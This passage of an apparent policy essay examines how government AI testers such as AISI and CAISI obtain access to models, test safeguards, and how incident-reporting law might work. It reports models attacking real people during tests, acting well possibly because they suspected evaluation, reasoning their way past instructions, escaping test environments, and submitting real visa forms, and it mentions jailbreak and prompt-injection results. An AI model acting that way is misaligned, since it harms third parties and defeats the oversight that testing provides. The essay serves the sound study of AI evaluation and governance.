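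But AISI did not give Anthropic full credit for the lower rates, because Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute them to better alignment, meaning a stronger tendency to act as intended. The suspicion of being in an alignment test appeared much more often in samples from the newer Anthropic models, and this may have been why they behaved well. It had appeared in only 2% of samples from Mythos 5.

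The rest of their findings were also unwelcome. When the researchers replayed the July incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 often continued its attack in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in three of 25 samples when they gave it a summary of its earlier work that included an explicit instruction not to. They thought it was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning it found bad arguments for the conclusion that let it finish its task.

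This makes it hard to argue that AISI had learned to soften its findings. The investigation came out 12 days after news of the reversal, and AISI presumably did much of the work while its future access was in doubt. During the interruption, AISI had also published a critical finding about OpenAI in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which came out on 28 September, four days after Politico's story. Neither publication rules out self-censorship elsewhere, but a tester afraid of losing access would probably have delayed at least one of them.

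### Was AISI too risky to trust with the model?

AISI had just let another Mythos model reach the open internet, which could have given Anthropic or the White House a more respectable reason to keep Mythos 5.1 from it. The institute had not finished its repairs on 1 September. Its riskiest cyber tests were still on hold, so it could not have run all its usual exercises on a new hacking model even if Anthropic had supplied one. The request also ended ten days after AISI announced that it could resume most testing, as one would expect if the White House had been waiting for the repairs.

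OpenAI's behaviour counts against this explanation. It let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, with the cyber filters off, although it had put the model in its "critical" category for hacking ability. To test it safely, AISI had another AI system simulate the responses to Astra's actions, so that none of those actions reached a real computer. Anthropic could have allowed the same kind of test for Mythos 5.1.

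Anthropic was also in a poor position to single out AISI for bad containment, because a misconfigured environment had let Anthropic's models reach the internet during another partner's tests. Anthropic might still have worried about a second accident.

The White House's stated reason was the security of US systems, not AISI's security. According to Stan, a senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure those systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This could mean giving American organisations time to protect themselves against a powerful new hacking tool. It could conceivably also cover a fear of leaks from foreign testers, but nobody involved appears to have publicly cited AISI's accident as a reason for withholding a model. Worry about containment may have made the request easier to justify, but there is no direct evidence that it led to the request.

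### A launch for Americans only

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic may have limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations for its own commercial or security reasons, which would have excluded AISI along with every other foreign body. Its launch post described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations".

This describes who got the model better than it explains why. In April, Anthropic kept the first Mythos from the public, but AISI still received it for safety testing. A limited release therefore did not have to exclude the institute, so something changed between April and September.

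Anthropic then said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". This suggests that the company may not have freely chosen an American launch, since it would not obviously have needed the government's help to widen one it had chosen itself. Jones also reported that Anthropic had developed its access scheme for life scientists with the government.

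The US government had already intervened over this family of models. In June it temporarily banned foreign users from Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could get round the model's safeguards. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both events came before the incident described in AISI's report, so the government's wish to control access to these models cannot have begun as a reaction to AISI's findings.

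### The evidence for a government instruction

The official who spoke to Politico described the request as routine. According to Stan, the official said that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If that is true, AISI would have lost early access to Mythos 5.1 even if it had published nothing that summer.

The official's claim fits the rest of the record fairly well, although the official had an obvious reason to make it, since a standing policy sounds less hostile to an ally than a rebuke. Such a policy explains why the request covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic, why Anthropic's launch post mentioned coordination with the government, and why AISI's access reportedly returned when Washington reversed its position. Butcher goes further, writing that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1.

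Butcher's version can be right only if the White House made its request by 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico reported it. The official's reference to an existing policy makes this plausible but does not prove it. Politico was more careful, reporting only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

The main difficulty is that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, which is odd if the policy covered every new frontier model. American agencies might have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it too. The government might also have been stricter about Mythos because of the trouble in June, or the policy might have been less uniform than the official claimed. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right. If the policy was less uniform, Anthropic's own preferences could also have mattered.

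Washington made a request and, as far as is known, issued no legal order, so Anthropic could presumably have refused. Its decision to comply was voluntary in much the same sense as its earlier decisions to let AISI test its models. But Anthropic had lost its foreign customers for part of June and had good reason to think refusing would be expensive.

A government instruction is therefore the best-supported explanation, and it probably led to the launch being limited to US organisations. Worry about AISI's containment may have contributed. Punishment for the August report has the least support, but nobody can rule it out as a minor motive, since Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and has not publicly said what it would have done without the request.

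Neither government has published the text of the request or the terms of its reversal, so Britain may have promised something in return. AISI may also still have to wait for American testers to finish before it sees a model. Accounts differ on which companies were involved, with Stan and The Straits Times naming OpenAI and Anthropic, and Butcher including Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could see again.

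### What AISI could have done differently

These months give supporters of independence some reassurance. AISI published a report that embarrassed Anthropic, then one that embarrassed OpenAI, then a second, more detailed report about Anthropic's model. Its relationship with Anthropic continued after all three. Its relationship with OpenAI seems to have continued too, since on 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that were run with the model's cyber filters switched off.

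Supporters of relying on goodwill can cite the quality of the October investigation. AISI could read the models' full reasoning and discuss its findings with Anthropic's researchers, which would have been much harder for a hostile tester to arrange. But Järviniemi and colleagues lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, so they could not properly test their suspicion that training had taught the model to put finishing its task first.

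Neither approach would have protected AISI from the White House, and the participation condition shows why. Let G be the cost to a developer of defying its own government. The developer now takes part only if

B − C − qH − G ≥ −R,

so the highest chance of an adverse publication that it will accept becomes

q ≤ (B + R − C − G) / H.

With the earlier figures (B = 6, C = 2, H = 20 and R = 0), the ceiling is 0.2 if the government does not object. If defying the government lowers the developer's payoff by 5, the ceiling falls to (6 − 2 − 5)/20, or −0.05. A probability cannot be negative, so the developer will refuse even a tester that never publishes anything. In that case, AISI could not have changed the developer's decision even by suppressing its August report and every other critical finding that year.

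If the Telegraph's account is right, a British minister recovered the access by privately lobbying Washington to withdraw its objection, which brought G back to zero. AISI had no contract or law it could use to challenge the request, and the companies owed it no explanation. A private evaluator would have had no minister to lobby for it, although an American evaluator might never have been treated this way.

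Dependence on a third party also makes it harder for a tester to learn from experience. In early September AISI's staff could see that Anthropic had left them out a month after a critical report, but outsiders did not yet know about the White House's request. If the staff knew no more than outsiders did, some might reasonably have blamed the report. A more timid institute could have softened its next publication and then, when access returned in October, concluded that self-censorship had worked, even though the dispute was mostly about something else.

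## What can testers learn from released models without permission?

Testers can start work on a released model without the developer's permission. How much they can learn depends mainly on whether the developer has published the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, so testers can examine it about as thoroughly as they like. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and testers without special access can only send it prompts with the safeguards on, as any customer can.

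### Downloading the model

Testers can evaluate a model with open weights without involving its developer. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the American centre downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI never queried Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not log the tests or see the questions. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out mistakes in its set-up.

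CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The best American models were well ahead of it on most of the harder tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
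| CTF-Archive-Diamond: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

CAISI's tests of the safeguards had mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

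CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. It acknowledged that its safeguard results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A tester that wanted to know the worst GLM-5.2 could do would have removed the refusals first, without needing Z.ai's help.

CAISI did need American developers' help with the other columns of the table, because it measured their models' capabilities with system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off, and the public cannot get those versions. If the developers stopped cooperating, CAISI could still test the next Chinese model, but it would lose its best way to judge how far that model was behind American ones.

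### Checking a developer's claims

Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI found a similar discrepancy with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, with 90% against 91%, but fell well behind on PortBench, with 44% against 60%.

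A gap like this can arise when a developer picks favourable tests or its model has seen the questions in training. To avoid both problems, CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results and included some that were not public. CAISI's own set-up can also lower scores. It notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', so a developer could fairly dispute a small difference.

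To combine many tests into one score, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. The method estimates the ability of each model, θ, and the difficulty of each task, δ, from the whole table of results at once. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI rescales the abilities so that each extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are one to one, so the odds for Opus 4.6 would be about three to one, or 75%. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. A single score makes the lag easy to grasp, but it doesn't show differences between subjects. A model can be close to the best in mathematics and far behind in hacking.

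### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from exercises for beginners to problems for people with ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older.

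The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

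AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, suggests that the gap may have stayed small. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said in August that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

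The American and British results support each other. CAISI, using different tests, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. Irregular, a private evaluator, ran its own copy of the model for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Open weights therefore allow the kind of independent recheck that kept auditors honest in Gujarat, and no developer can prevent it.

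A government tester that lost all access to closed models could also use the gap to estimate how long it would have to wait to study similar abilities in an open model. If the gap held, it could study today's best hacking abilities about four to seven months later. But by then criminals could download the same open model, and the tester would still know nothing about the closed models' particular flaws.

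### Whose models does the American centre report on?

CAISI published its first large public assessment of Chinese models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised the assessment, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

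NIST published these findings with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so the choice of subject was political even if the measurements were sound.

CAISI's later reports give some reason to trust its measurements, because they include findings favourable to Chinese models that a centre wanting only to promote American products could have left out. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

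CAISI does not appear to have published anything comparable about an American closed model since it took that name. In NIST's list of the centre's announcements, the assessments of particular models concern Chinese ones, apart from joint testing with AISI before the change of name. The Chinese models include some from DeepSeek and Z.ai and two from Moonshot AI. The first Moonshot model was Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, the month of its release.

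These reports include American models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and several Claude models as the public uses them. It therefore had the data to write about how well American safeguards work, and its mandate from NIST covers both "U.S. and adversary" systems. But readers have to find the figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 in a report about a rival model, which does not discuss the American models' weaknesses separately.

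The centre may have avoided such reports to keep American developers' goodwill, but political instructions could produce the same result. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration reportedly told the centre in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The centre published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following month, so any such order either made an exception for Chinese models or did not last.

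The centre publishes detailed findings about companies that have no agreement with it to lose, and very little about companies that do. An outsider looking for signs of capture should find that pattern more worrying than any single report. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. Taken literally, the claim that it stopped is too strong, since NIST's list includes an item on GLM-5.3 and guidance issued under the centre's newest name.

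### Testing a closed model as a customer

Public access is best suited to testing safeguards, because the tester wants to know what an ordinary user can make the model do. A tester can try jailbreaks, plant malicious instructions in a document that an AI agent will read, or check whether a flaw the developer says it has fixed can still be exploited. The public version is better for these tests than the one a developer shares before release, since it is the version people use. But the public version is much worse for measuring what the model could do without its safeguards, because a low score may only mean that a filter worked.

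Developers can also make such tests difficult. Their terms of service may forbid customers to attack the safeguards, which a jailbreak test has to do. A developer that notices the attempts can suspend the account, as some independent researchers fear. A university researcher might open another account under a false name, but a government institute could hardly do this routinely and then publish the results as fair testing.

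Testers also face a risk from computer misuse laws, which generally punish people who use a computer system without authorisation. A tester that has broken the terms of service may be unsure whether it is still authorised. A company is unlikely to sue its own government over a jailbreak test, but even a weak legal threat could end a small research group's project.

Closed models can also change without notice. AISI points out that a developer can adjust a closed model overnight, but no provider can alter an open-weight model once someone has a copy. If a developer quietly fixes a flaw after a tester finds it, customers are safer, but nobody can confirm the tester's report. The developer may also have changed something else, so earlier results may no longer apply.

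A tester can detect large changes by sending the same prompts at regular intervals. Suppose it sends 200 harmful requests each week, and the share that the model answers falls from 30% to 10%. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 3.9 percentage points. The fall is about five times that, so the developer has almost certainly changed something. If the share falls only from 10% to 8%, the standard error is about 2.9 points, and the tester cannot tell whether the developer changed something or the share fell by chance.

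### A safe harbour for testers

Developers could remove some of these obstacles by offering a safe harbour, a promise to protect testers who act in good faith. For legal protection, they would promise not to sue testers who followed agreed rules, such as leaving other customers' data alone and reporting serious flaws to the developer before publishing them. For technical protection, they would promise not to suspend these testers' accounts for their testing, or to restore the accounts promptly if an automated system suspended them.

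One objection is that criminals would claim to be testers. A developer could deal with much of this by asking testers to register beforehand and keep records of their work. Someone would then have to decide who qualified. If the developer decided, it could admit only friendly testers, and testers would again depend on its goodwill. An independent panel would be a better judge, although the developer would still have to agree to follow its decisions.

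A developer's promise also cannot legally bind a public prosecutor, or a third party whose systems are damaged by a careless test. In AISI's accident in July 2026, AI agents under test attacked real people. After that, any sensible rules would withhold protection from tests that could reach the open internet.

For a government institute, the technical half of a safe harbour is probably more useful than the legal half, because the institute is more likely to have its account suspended than to be sued. Both halves protect only testing of the public version, with its safeguards in place, which is less access than AISI already gets from developers when relations are good.

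### The comparison with crash tests

Car safety is a familiar example of testing products after they go on sale. Euro NCAP, a European programme, publishes car safety ratings based on crash tests. A crash tester can in principle buy a car from a dealer, and the manufacturer has no simple way to prevent the sale. Developers of public AI models are in a similar position, because they cannot easily earn money from a model while hiding it from testers.

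A regular public rating of AI safeguards could work much the same way. Suppose a tester used ordinary accounts to send the same 500 harmful requests to every major model each quarter, and published how many each answered. Customers could compare the companies, and a developer with a bad result would have a reason to improve before the next quarter. Treating every firm alike would also make favouritism easier to spot.

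However, the tester would have to keep its requests secret, which is less important in a crash test. A manufacturer that knows how a car will hit the barrier can strengthen it for that collision, and its customers will be safer in similar collisions. A developer that knows the 500 requests can improve its rating by training the model on those alone, without making it much safer. Using public accounts makes secrecy harder because the developer can see every prompt it receives, so the tester would need to write new requests for each round.

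AI models also differ from cars in how quickly they reach users. A new car reaches its buyers gradually, so a poor rating in the first months can still protect most of them. Millions of people may use a new AI model on its first day, and one person with a dangerous purpose may be enough to do harm. NIST (2026) published CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 31 days after the model became available for anyone to download. That is quick for a 21-page technical assessment, but by then anyone who wanted the model for hacking could have been using it for a month.

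Open-weight models allow the most thorough tests, but their developers are the least able to act on the results. The developer of a closed model can respond to a fault by switching the model off or adding a filter. AISI calls the risk from releasing a dangerous open-weight model "persistent and irreversible", because people can keep their copies, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

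A staged release partly solves this problem. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July, when the company could still have decided not to publish the weights. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In the multi-step attack "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

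Moonshot could not have repaired a serious flaw in four days, but it could have postponed releasing the weights. The way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Scores on that benchmark can shift with the set-up; CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 earlier that month had put its score at 21.4% rather than 24%. If developers routinely left a few weeks between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, testers could warn the public before that irreversible step, even without the developer's agreement.

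### How the fallback affects early access

The possibility of testing a model after release can also make a developer more willing to share it beforehand. In the participation condition, a developer that refuses a test pays only the cost of refusing, R. But suppose there is a chance, s, that the tester will find a serious flaw in the public version and publish it anyway. If that does the same harm, H, as any other adverse finding, the developer takes part when

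B − C − qH ≥ −R − sH,

which gives

q ≤ (B + R − C) / H + s.

With the earlier figures (B = 6, C = 2, H = 20 and R = 0), the ceiling on q was 0.2. If s is 0.15, the ceiling rises to 0.35. The tester can then publish more of what it finds before release, because the developer would risk some bad publicity even if it refused access. The effect may be larger in practice, since a flaw that becomes public after launch probably does more harm than one the developer had time to fix.

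The value of s depends heavily on the kind of flaw. It could be high for a weak safeguard, since outsiders often find jailbreaks, but it would be close to zero for a dangerous ability that the filters usually hide. In that case, the threat of a later test would give the developer little reason to cooperate. To make the threat credible, a tester therefore has to regularly find embarrassing flaws through the public interface and publish them.

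The threat disappears for models that a company never releases. Developers can use these models for their own research, where one that sabotages its work or escapes its controls might do serious damage. Even a restricted release can give outside testers a misleading picture. In CAISI's results for ExploitBench, the better of the two American models on general sale scored 40.7%, while Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57.2%. A government that tested only what it could buy or download would not have known about that difference until a comparable model went on sale.

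## Can legal protection persuade companies to share safety information?

Legal protection can remove some of a company's reasons for not disclosing a danger, but the main American precedent provides little evidence that such protection makes companies share more information. Governments need companies to share because outsiders cannot buy or download a developer's internal test results or accident records.

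### What a company risks by reporting

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a State Department form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications.

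A cautious lawyer could have given Anthropic several reasons to say nothing. Once the government holds a document, a journalist or a rival can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone the model had harmed could use it in a lawsuit, and the agency that received it could pass it to another agency that could punish the company. If the report drew on lawyers' advice, sharing it might waive legal privilege, the right to keep such advice out of court. If Anthropic also warned its competitors, they might all face a claim under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between rivals.

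Congress dealt with much the same worries about hacking in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People usually call the law CISA 2015. CISA is also the name of the government's cybersecurity agency, and neither is related to CAISI, the testing centre. The table lists the Act's protection against each risk, based on the statute in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* and the advice to companies in CISA's *Non-Federal Entity Guidance* (2024).

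| Risk | Protection in the 2015 Act | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone requests the document | Exemption from federal and state freedom-of-information laws | Leaks, and anything the company must disclose under other laws |
| Someone sues | A shield against lawsuits over the act of sharing | Lawsuits over the harm itself |
| Another agency punishes the company | A ban on using the information to regulate lawful activity | Unlawful activity, and evidence that the agency finds by itself |
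| The company loses legal privilege or a trade secret | Sharing with the federal government waives neither | Information that the company gives to a foreign tester, such as AISI |
| Competitors face an antitrust claim | Exemption for exchanging threat information | Agreements about anything else, such as release dates |

### How the 2015 Act works

The Act protects only two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is a technical detail that helps to identify a threat, such as an odd pattern of network traffic. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or limits an attack. Before sharing either, a company has to remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. According to CISA, sending the entire hard drive of a hacked computer, for example, may fall outside the Act, but sending indicators extracted from it would be covered.

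A company's protection also depends on where it sends the information. If it uses the Department of Homeland Security's system, it gets every protection in the table. If it sends the indicator to a different agency, it keeps the freedom-of-information and antitrust exemptions but usually loses the protection from lawsuits, even if that agency immediately forwards the indicator to Homeland Security.

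Under this rule, an AI developer that reported a weakness directly to the people testing its model would probably not get the Act's legal protection, because the American testing centre, now called CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department. The Act makes an exception for a company that talks to its own regulator about a threat, but CAISI isn't a regulator.

The president could solve this by designating a second official channel, with 30 days' notice to Congress. The Commerce Department looks eligible, but the text on GovInfo excludes the Defense Department and the NSA. Their exclusion is awkward because the NSA already has a leading role in the government's voluntary testing scheme. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is also to build the system through which AI companies report incidents.

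It is debatable how much AI safety information counts as an indicator. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share information about threats. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel says the current definitions could arguably cover a lot of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add things like distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another one on its answers. A jailbreak might well qualify already because it gets past a security measure, but a model's score on a biology test almost certainly wouldn't.

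Congress wrote the Act mainly for victims, but the developer in an AI incident is often closer to being the culprit, and updating the definitions would not fix that. A bank that shares the address of a server that attacked it is reporting somebody else's crime, whereas Anthropic was reporting what its own model had done. The Act bars agencies from using shared information against lawful activity, but not against unlawful activity, so a developer whose model had illegally broken into a computer could not count on that protection.

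The antitrust exemption is narrow too. It lets developers tell each other about attacks on their models and help each other stop them. But if five developers agreed not to release any model until CAISSI had had it for thirty days, the exemption would probably not cover them, even if their reasons were good, because they would be coordinating release dates. A developer that wanted to give testers more time would be legally safer deciding alone, but a rival might then launch first.

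The Act also gives the government no way to pressure a company that stays silent. Under the text on GovInfo, agencies gain no power to demand information or to make federal contracts conditional on sharing it, and companies that don't take part face no liability under the Act. In the participation condition, the Act can reduce the burden of cooperating but cannot raise R, what a company loses by refusing.

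### A protection that keeps expiring

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods, through government funding bills. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) counts "a handful". In September 2026 Congress extended the Act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again.

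Most of those involved want a longer renewal. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for one, and banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call reports that Paul would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, an issue that has little to do with sharing threat information.

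Legal protection that may lapse in a few weeks gives a developer little reason to build a reporting system that will run for years. Anything the developer shared during a gap might also be unprotected. One Senate bill would have covered the 2025 gap retroactively, but lawyers could not sensibly advise clients to rely on a bill that might never pass.

### Did companies share more?

The most detailed evidence comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that CISA created in 2016 to pass cyber threat indicators between governments and companies. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tracked its use in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

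| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The Act was in force throughout, so legal protection cannot explain these swings. The largest came from single participants joining or leaving. A federal partner that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped taking part in 2022. In 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined and supplied more than 4 million indicators to each of two main collections, so everyone else supplied at most about 2.3 million.

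The number of participants is probably a better guide to whether the Act persuades companies to share. It grew for four years and then fell by almost two-thirds, from 252 participants outside the federal government in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The inspector general blamed CISA's failure to recruit more participants on inadequate outreach, and did not mention legal risk as a cause.

The system grew in 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information shared. In some cases the information was not good enough to identify or stop a threat, according to a passage quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. The companies interviewed for the 2025 report found the system useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants that the inspectors approached gave any feedback, and satisfied users may have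 been more willing to reply.

The Act's recent troubles allow a crude test of whether companies share mainly because of its protections. If so, they should have cut back once the protections became unreliable. Roll Call reports that Daniel had not seen "too much change", although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the Act. Still, it suggests that legal protection matters most to companies that have not yet begun to share, which may include AI developers with no settled habit of reporting their accidents.

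None of this shows that the Act failed, because nobody knows how much companies would have shared without it, and the inspector general's figures don't include what companies told each other privately. But legislators who copied the Act for AI could not promise a steady flow of useful reports.

### The threat and the offer of 2026

In 2026, AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had escaped from tests, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had found out, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

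The White House first responded with a demand from its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the task force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It said the process was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and pointed out that it did not specify any penalties. The statement mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cited no law that required them to report.

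A company's lawyers could also read that statement as a reason to stay silent. The task force told companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court for deceiving consumers. A developer that reported an accident to the task force would therefore be informing someone whose agency could sue it. The task force also demanded "full transparency" to the public, which is almost the opposite of the secrecy that the 2015 Act promises.

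Stan reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The same month, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

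By November the task force was discussing how to reassure companies about legal risk, but accounts differ on which companies. According to The Express Tribune, its members met on 12 November and discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. For AI developers, the story mentions only progress on standards for reporting incidents.

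Emergent, which sells AI tools for building apps, reported in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* that the task force had urged federal agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months if they disclosed critical incidents. This is weak evidence that developers who disclose incidents would be protected. Emergent dated the meeting two days late, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) noted that Reuters had described a discussion of possible approaches, with no new legal protection.

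Even if the report is right, the relief would be limited, because the White House can ask federal agencies not to bring cases but can't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey found it hard to keep track of all the lawsuits and investigations by late October, including a suit by Iowa's attorney general against OpenAI. Only legislation could protect a developer from most of these.

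### What secrecy and immunity can hide

Confidential reporting can give a careless company an excuse. A developer might discover in March that its model will help with a dangerous task, report this to the government in confidence, and release the model unchanged in April. If someone gets hurt in June, the developer can say that it told the authorities. If officials did nothing with the report, they would have their own reason to keep it hidden. This is a form of capture that can arise from shared embarrassment, even if the officials and the company are not friendly.

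The 2015 Act goes a long way towards this kind of secrecy. Agencies must withhold shared indicators from the public "without discretion", so an official cannot release one in answer to a freedom-of-information request, even if they think the public should see it. A similar rule for AI safety reports would make it very difficult to follow Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to bring in an outside group to watch the regulator.

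Legal protection might also prevent a tester from publishing its own results. If a developer hands over a confidential record of a flaw and the tester then finds the same flaw, the developer's lawyers may argue that the finding is protected information. A developer could exploit this by handing over everything it knew in the first week. The best solution is to protect the document but not the facts in it, so that the tester may publish anything it can demonstrate with its own tests.

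### Rewarding the report without forgiving the accident

Immunity can also weaken a company's reasons to prevent accidents, but how much depends on how the immunity is designed. Suppose a regulator would fine a company 100 for a careless accident, and has a 30% chance of proving the case if the company says nothing. The company then stays silent, because silence costs it 30 on average and confessing costs it 100.

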